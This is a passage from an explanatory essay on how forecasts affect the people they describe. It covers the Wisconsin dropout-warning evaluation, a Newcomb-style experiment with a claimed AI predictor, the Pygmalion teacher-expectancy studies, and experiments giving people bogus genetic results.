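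The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and the moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both results are compatible with no effect, but they don't show that the effect was zero. An increase of five points would matter, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles.

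The interval is also evidence against self-fulfilment. If the label had led teachers to give up on pupils, graduation rates would have been lower for pupils just inside the line. The interval excludes a fall of more than about two points, so any such effect must have been small or outweighed by help. This applies only to pupils near the line, and a label might do more damage to a pupil with a much lower score.

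The scores were too pessimistic. White pupils with an 80% graduation rate had scores of around 0.35, and other pupils with the same rate had scores closer to 0.6. Help from schools can't be the main reason pupils did better than predicted, because the threshold results show an effect of about five points, and the gap for white pupils was 45. Schools that started with the lowest scores would have reached white pupils before equally at-risk pupils of other races.

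*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department never prescribed what schools should do in response to a score and never systematically collected data on the help that pupils received. The small average effect could therefore mean that schools did nothing, that they did something ineffective, or that tutoring for some pupils offset low expectations of others.

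Trials elsewhere found modest benefits. In 2014 the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to use an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that such systems also reduce course failure. Perdomo and colleagues report that the trial found no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grade averages. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to measure graduation.

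The Wisconsin researchers doubt that individual scores were needed. Five schools produced 10% of the state's dropouts. Within a school, a pupil's own record added little to what could be predicted from school and district data, and the researchers calculate that choosing pupils by their surroundings would have targeted help at least as well. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be a "much more actionable way" to raise graduation rates. The finding supports Véliz's preference for forecasts about populations, at least in a state as segregated as Wisconsin. The researchers warn against assuming that the same is true in a place like New York City.

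### Finding out what would have happened

None of these records show what would have happened to the same person or place without the forecast. Comparing users with non-users doesn't show it either. The Wisconsin districts that used the warning system most already had more poor pupils and lower graduation rates, so a simple comparison would have made the system look harmful. Checking forecasts against outcomes also doesn't show what would have happened without them, as the radiotherapy example showed.

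Comparing cases just above and below a cut-off, as in Wisconsin, is the easiest remedy, because institutions already use cut-offs and the records already exist. It works only if people can't adjust their scores to land on the preferred side. It also uses only the cases near the line, so the estimate for Wisconsin's high-risk label rests on 1,888 of 215,000 pupils, which is why the interval is so wide.

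Institutions can also introduce a system in stages. If a state switches it on in some districts each year, the districts still waiting show what would have happened without it. The comparison is fair if the state chooses the order at random, and much less fair if the most worried districts go first. The two groups must also have little effect on each other, which may not hold for policing because patrols may move crime into neighbouring districts.

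The most reliable way to measure a forecast's effect is to withhold it at random, as the trial in 73 schools did and as Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle would do automatically. Doctors can't ethically decide at random whose life support to withdraw, so Lagebrant and colleagues had to rely on differences between countries. Withholding a warning label from random pupils doesn't raise this ethical problem while nobody knows whether the label helps. In the four year groups the researchers studied, about 24,000 pupils were high-risk. If the department had hidden the label for a random half of them, it could have measured the label's effect on graduation to within about 1.2 percentage points, and the first year group's results would have arrived in 2018.

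## Experiments: how people act when told they have been predicted

Experimenters can make up a forecast instead of withholding a real one from some people. A randomly chosen prediction contains no information about the person who receives it, so if people who receive different predictions then behave differently, the predictions must have caused the difference.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the closest test of AI as an oracle. In four online experiments with 1,305 people, Naito and Shirado told participants that an AI system had predicted their choices, although no system had, and recorded how many gave up money as a result.

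### Newcomb's problem for a dollar

The experiments adapt a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor who is almost never wrong offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, and you have to decide whether to take one or both.

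In Naito and Shirado's version, Box A always holds $1, and Box B holds either $3 or nothing:

| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both | $4 | $1 |

Participants knew these rules and knew their choice could no longer affect what was in Box B. They didn't know what the AI had predicted or how often it was right.

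The argument for taking both boxes is that it pays a dollar more whatever the AI predicted. Philosophers call this causal reasoning because it considers only what the choice can cause. Evidential reasoning treats the choice as evidence of what the AI has already done. If the AI predicts well, people who take only B usually find $3 there, and people who take both usually find B empty, so by this reasoning a person should take only B. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning is right.

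Evidential reasoning favours taking only box B only if the predictor is accurate enough. If it is right with probability p, people who take only B can expect 3p dollars, and people who take both boxes can expect 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars. The first amount is larger only when p is above two-thirds. With Nozick's much larger prize, the threshold falls to 50.05%.

The first two experiments compared the AI with a random device, such as a spinning wheel, that filled Box B under the same rules. In the third, participants read about three imaginary situations. In one, a company had already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would pursue interviews elsewhere, and they had to accept or decline another firm's interview. The table shows how many people gave up the sure gain:

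| Experiment | Random device or no prediction | AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 26% | 41% | not tested |
| Study 2 (601 people), no chat | 15.3% | 45% | not tested |
| Study 2, chat or trial draws first | 15.3% | 42% | not tested |
| Study 3 (303 people), imaginary situations | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Pooling the first two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds here are the number of people who gave up the dollar divided by the number who kept it. The share who gave it up rose by a smaller factor, from 18% to 43%, which suggests that the AI changed the choice of about one person in four. They write that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority, but that count includes people who would probably have given up the dollar with a spinning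 wheel too.

The chat in Study 2 was with GPT-4.1, a language model instructed to make the participant feel "Understood" and "Predicted" and to end by announcing that it knew what they would do next. The chat made no significant difference, so the words "AI system" were apparently enough. Participants never learned the prediction before choosing, so they could not have been obeying it as a veiled command.

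Human experts produce the effect too, and in the imaginary situations they swayed somewhat more people than the AI did (odds ratio 1.67, p = 0.032). Some participants said they distrusted AI or thought it was unsuited to judging job applicants.

### Why people gave up the dollar

Taking only Box B isn't necessarily irrational, as Naito and Shirado acknowledge, because evidential reasoning can recommend it. But participants' reported beliefs don't fit that defence well. In Study 2 they thought, on average, that the AI would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy the expected payoff is $1.86 for taking only B and $2.14 for taking both, so evidential reasoning favours taking both. Some participants must have put the accuracy above two-thirds, where taking only B has the higher expected payoff, but people who took only B were not significantly more confident in the AI than people who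 took both.

Naito and Shirado suggest that a second attitude also matters, which they call internal coherence, or a person's tendency to act as they expect to act. Someone who has it treats the prediction and their eventual choice as linked, while someone without it can expect to be predicted and still feel free to take both boxes. This may be right, but the researchers did not measure the attitude directly and instead inferred it from the same choices it is supposed to explain.

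Participants' explanations suggest mixed motives. One assumed that the AI was highly accurate and concluded that the only way to do well was to commit fully to Box B, which is evidential reasoning. Another expected the AI to predict a careful choice and "did the opposite", treating the AI as an opponent to outwit. This participant misread the payoffs, because if the AI had predicted the careful choice of both boxes, Box B would have been empty. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to take only Box B, while beliefs about free will and determinism made no detectable difference.

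Naito and Shirado report that giving up the dollar reduced participants' earnings by 10.7% to 42.9% compared with people who always take both boxes, depending on what the AI was set to predict. Compared with the groups that faced a random device, the loss was about 6.5% to 30%.

The stakes were also tiny. A person may give up a dollar out of curiosity but think much harder about a salary. On the other hand, real predictive systems have track records, and a system with a good record might sway more people than an AI that participants knew nothing about.

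### Five rounds with the same prediction

In Study 4, 201 people played the game five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. It predicted "only B" every time for half of them and "both" every time for the other half. Neither prediction was based on anything about the participant.

The accuracy of the arbitrary predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The improvement came from the people who were always predicted to take both boxes. They kept finding Box B empty, and by the last round about 69% of them were taking both. In the other group, just under half took only B in the last round, about as many as before. Someone who saw only the accuracy rate might have concluded that the AI was learning about its users.

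The prediction fulfilled itself because it determined the payoffs, and people learned from the payoffs. This didn't require any faith in AI, and participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout. The same mechanism explains why the lender that charged more to borrowers with worse scores got more defaults.

More puzzlingly, 31% of the people facing an empty box still took only that box in the last round. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15.3% who did so with a random device in Study 2, and conclude that the AI kept influencing people even after its predictions had repeatedly failed. But the people in Study 2 played only once, and Study 4 had no random group. Repetition also gives people an ordinary reason to leave the dollar. Someone who thinks the AI learns from past rounds may give up a dollar now so that it predicts they will take only B next time,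 which would put $3 in the box.

### Horoscopes and AI predictions

Two years earlier, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, asked whether people who believe AI predictions about themselves also believe horoscopes. The 238 participants gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played a game in which they invested an imaginary $10,000 over ten rounds. They then read three predictions of how they would invest, one supposedly based on astrology, one on their personality and one on an AI analysis of their behaviour.

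The researchers had written all the predictions in advance. Half of the participants were told that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half that they were impulsive and would earn less. The three sources gave each person essentially the same message, each with a different introduction. Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 for validity, reliability, usefulness and how personal it seemed.

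Participants found the made-up predictions fairly convincing, with a baseline validity rating of 5.1 for a favourable AI prediction. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality reading scored about the same as the AI. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, so whether a prediction was favourable affected its rating more than whether it came from AI or astrology.

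People who believed one source tended to believe the others. With other characteristics held constant, people who rated the astrological prediction one point higher rated the AI's 0.31 points higher on average, and those who rated the personality reading one point higher rated the AI's 0.46 points higher. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition". But the correlation could also arise because someone who stays calm about money will find the description "rational investor" accurate whichever source supplies it.

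The link with paranormal belief is better evidence, because the researchers measured that belief with a separate questionnaire. Participants who scored one standard deviation above average on it rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid. But four of the fifteen questions concern ordinary religious beliefs, such as whether God or heaven exists. A favourable attitude to AI had an effect of about the same size. People who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking were not significantly more sceptical.

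The ratings are also evidence against the idea that participants deferred to the AI as an oracle. Participants rated the AI's reliability, which covers trust in the source, 0.91 points lower than the validity of what it told them. The reliability rating was about 4.2, close to the middle of the scale. Many participants seem to have accepted the description because it suited them rather than because they trusted the AI. The study measured only opinions, whereas the boxes experiments measured what people would give up.

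### Teachers and late bloomers

A forecast can also affect someone who never hears it, by changing how another person treats them. In 1965 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson ran the classic experiment at a California elementary school they called Oak School. They gave the pupils an ordinary intelligence test under a false name, the Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition. They told teachers that the test had identified children who were about to make rapid intellectual progress, but they had picked these children, about a fifth of the school, at random.

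*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) reported that the chosen children gained 12.2 IQ points over the year and the others gained 8.4. Almost all of the advantage came from the 19 chosen children in the two youngest grades. Chosen first-graders gained 27.4 points against 12.0 for their classmates, and chosen second-graders gained 16.5 against 7.0. In grades three to six, the two groups did about equally well overall.

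Critics attacked the measurements. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) lists five chosen children with implausible scores, including one that rose from 17 to 110 and another that rose from 113 to 211. Without those five children, the difference between the groups disappeared. Robert Thorndike objected that teachers had given the final tests themselves and might have coached the children they expected to do well. Rosenthal and a colleague had already repeated the experiment in two middle-class schools in the Midwest, where the chosen children had no advantage in total IQ.

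The effect did not vanish altogether in later work, but it shrank. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments and found an average gain of 0.11 standard deviations, or under two IQ points. The gain depended on how long the teachers had known their pupils when the researchers gave them the false forecast:

| Time teachers had known the pupils | Experiments | Average effect in IQ points |
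|---|---|---|
| No time | 4 | 4.8 |
| One week | 3 | 3.9 |
| Two weeks | 3 | 1.2 |
| More than two weeks | 8 | −0.6 |

(The last column converts Raudenbush's figures, taking one standard deviation as 15 points.) Coaching doesn't seem to explain the early effect, since it also appeared when the testers didn't know which children the researchers had picked. Raudenbush warns that the researchers who reached teachers early also tended to try harder to convince them. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a teacher who has taught a child for months has better evidence than a researcher's list and ignores the list.

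This matters for risk scores because many of the people who use them, such as lenders and judges, are like a teacher on the first day of term. They may know almost nothing about a person beyond what is in the file, so they have little basis for correcting a bad forecast. The comparison is imperfect because a teacher has a whole year to influence a pupil, while a judge may see a defendant for ten minutes.

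Teachers' own expectations are mostly right. Jussim estimates that accuracy accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between what teachers expect and how pupils later perform on achievement tests, and self-fulfilment for the rest. A teacher's forecast can therefore contain knowledge of a pupil and also help to bring about the result. For grades, which the teachers themselves assign, accuracy accounts for only about half of the link, because biased marking adds to any real effect on learning.

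Some of the strongest effects on record are among African-American pupils, pupils from poorer families and pupils with a history of low achievement. Jussim suggests that diagnostic labels such as "learning disabled" can also have powerful effects because teachers regard them as scientific. A computer's risk category may have similar credibility. But Jussim concludes that high expectations probably help pupils more than low ones harm them, which is some reassurance against Véliz's fear that forecasts of failure produce failure. The Oak School experiment did not test the effect of low expectations, because Rosenthal and Jacobson planted only favourable forecasts.

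### Genetic forecasts and the body

In *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (2018), Bradley Turnwald and colleagues examined whether a forecast can change a person's body. They tested participants' genes, then randomly assigned them to be told that they had either a high-risk or a protective version of a gene related to obesity. One experiment, with 116 people, concerned a gene linked to fitness. The other, with 107, concerned a gene linked to feeling full after eating.

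The randomly assigned genetic result changed how long people could run, how hard the exercise felt, and how their heart and lungs responded. In the eating experiment, it changed how full people felt and their bodies' physical signs of fullness. The changes matched what participants had been told about their genes, and were sometimes larger than the differences associated with their actual genes. For an hour or so, a false forecast that someone believed could therefore predict their physical response better than a true one.

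A recent experiment on stress suggests that this doesn't happen with every kind of forecast. In *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026) took cheek swabs from 76 people and gave them false genetic reports. Some were told that they were prone to stress, some that they were not, and some that they were not but had a raised risk of diabetes. All of them then did a mock job interview on camera and had to count backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17.

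Participants who believed they were prone to stress worried more about their result, rating their concern at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 1.4 and 1.9 in the other groups. They were also more restless at some points. But the forecast did not measurably change how their heart rate, blood pressure or levels of the stress hormone cortisol responded.

With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Vogel and colleagues also point out that people already know a lot about how they handle stress, so one false report may have little effect on them. Raudenbush's teachers were in a similar position once they knew their pupils. Few people have comparable experience of what their fitness genes do.

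### How far the results travel

The experiments show that a forecast can affect people even when it is inaccurate. The AI in the boxes game made no predictions, and the lists of late bloomers and many of the genetic results were false.

The experiments don't show how often hearing a forecast changes what people do outside the laboratory. An experimenter makes sure people hear the forecast, tries to make it believable, and gives them a task it can affect. A borrower may never see her credit score, and an applicant may not believe a hiring model's prediction. The lender or employer may still act on the prediction, but that is a different mechanism, and these experiments measure only how people respond to forecasts about themselves.

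When researchers have given people real forecasts in ordinary life, the effects on behaviour have often been undetectable. Trials of health warnings meant to encourage exercise are one example. In *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, 569 healthy adults in Cambridgeshire received standard lifestyle advice, either alone or with an estimate of their own risk of diabetes. Eight weeks later, the estimates had made no significant difference to their physical activity. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, which pools six studies with 1,704 people, likewise found no evidence that genetic forecasts changed physical activity.

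These results are compatible with Turnwald's, since he measured performance in a single session and not whether people took up running. They also don't rule out slower effects. Vogel and colleagues describe a study of people with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. About eight months after learning they had the variant, carriers did worse on memory tests than carriers who didn't know. In that case the forecast was genuine, so a poor memory score might have looked like the first sign that it was coming true.
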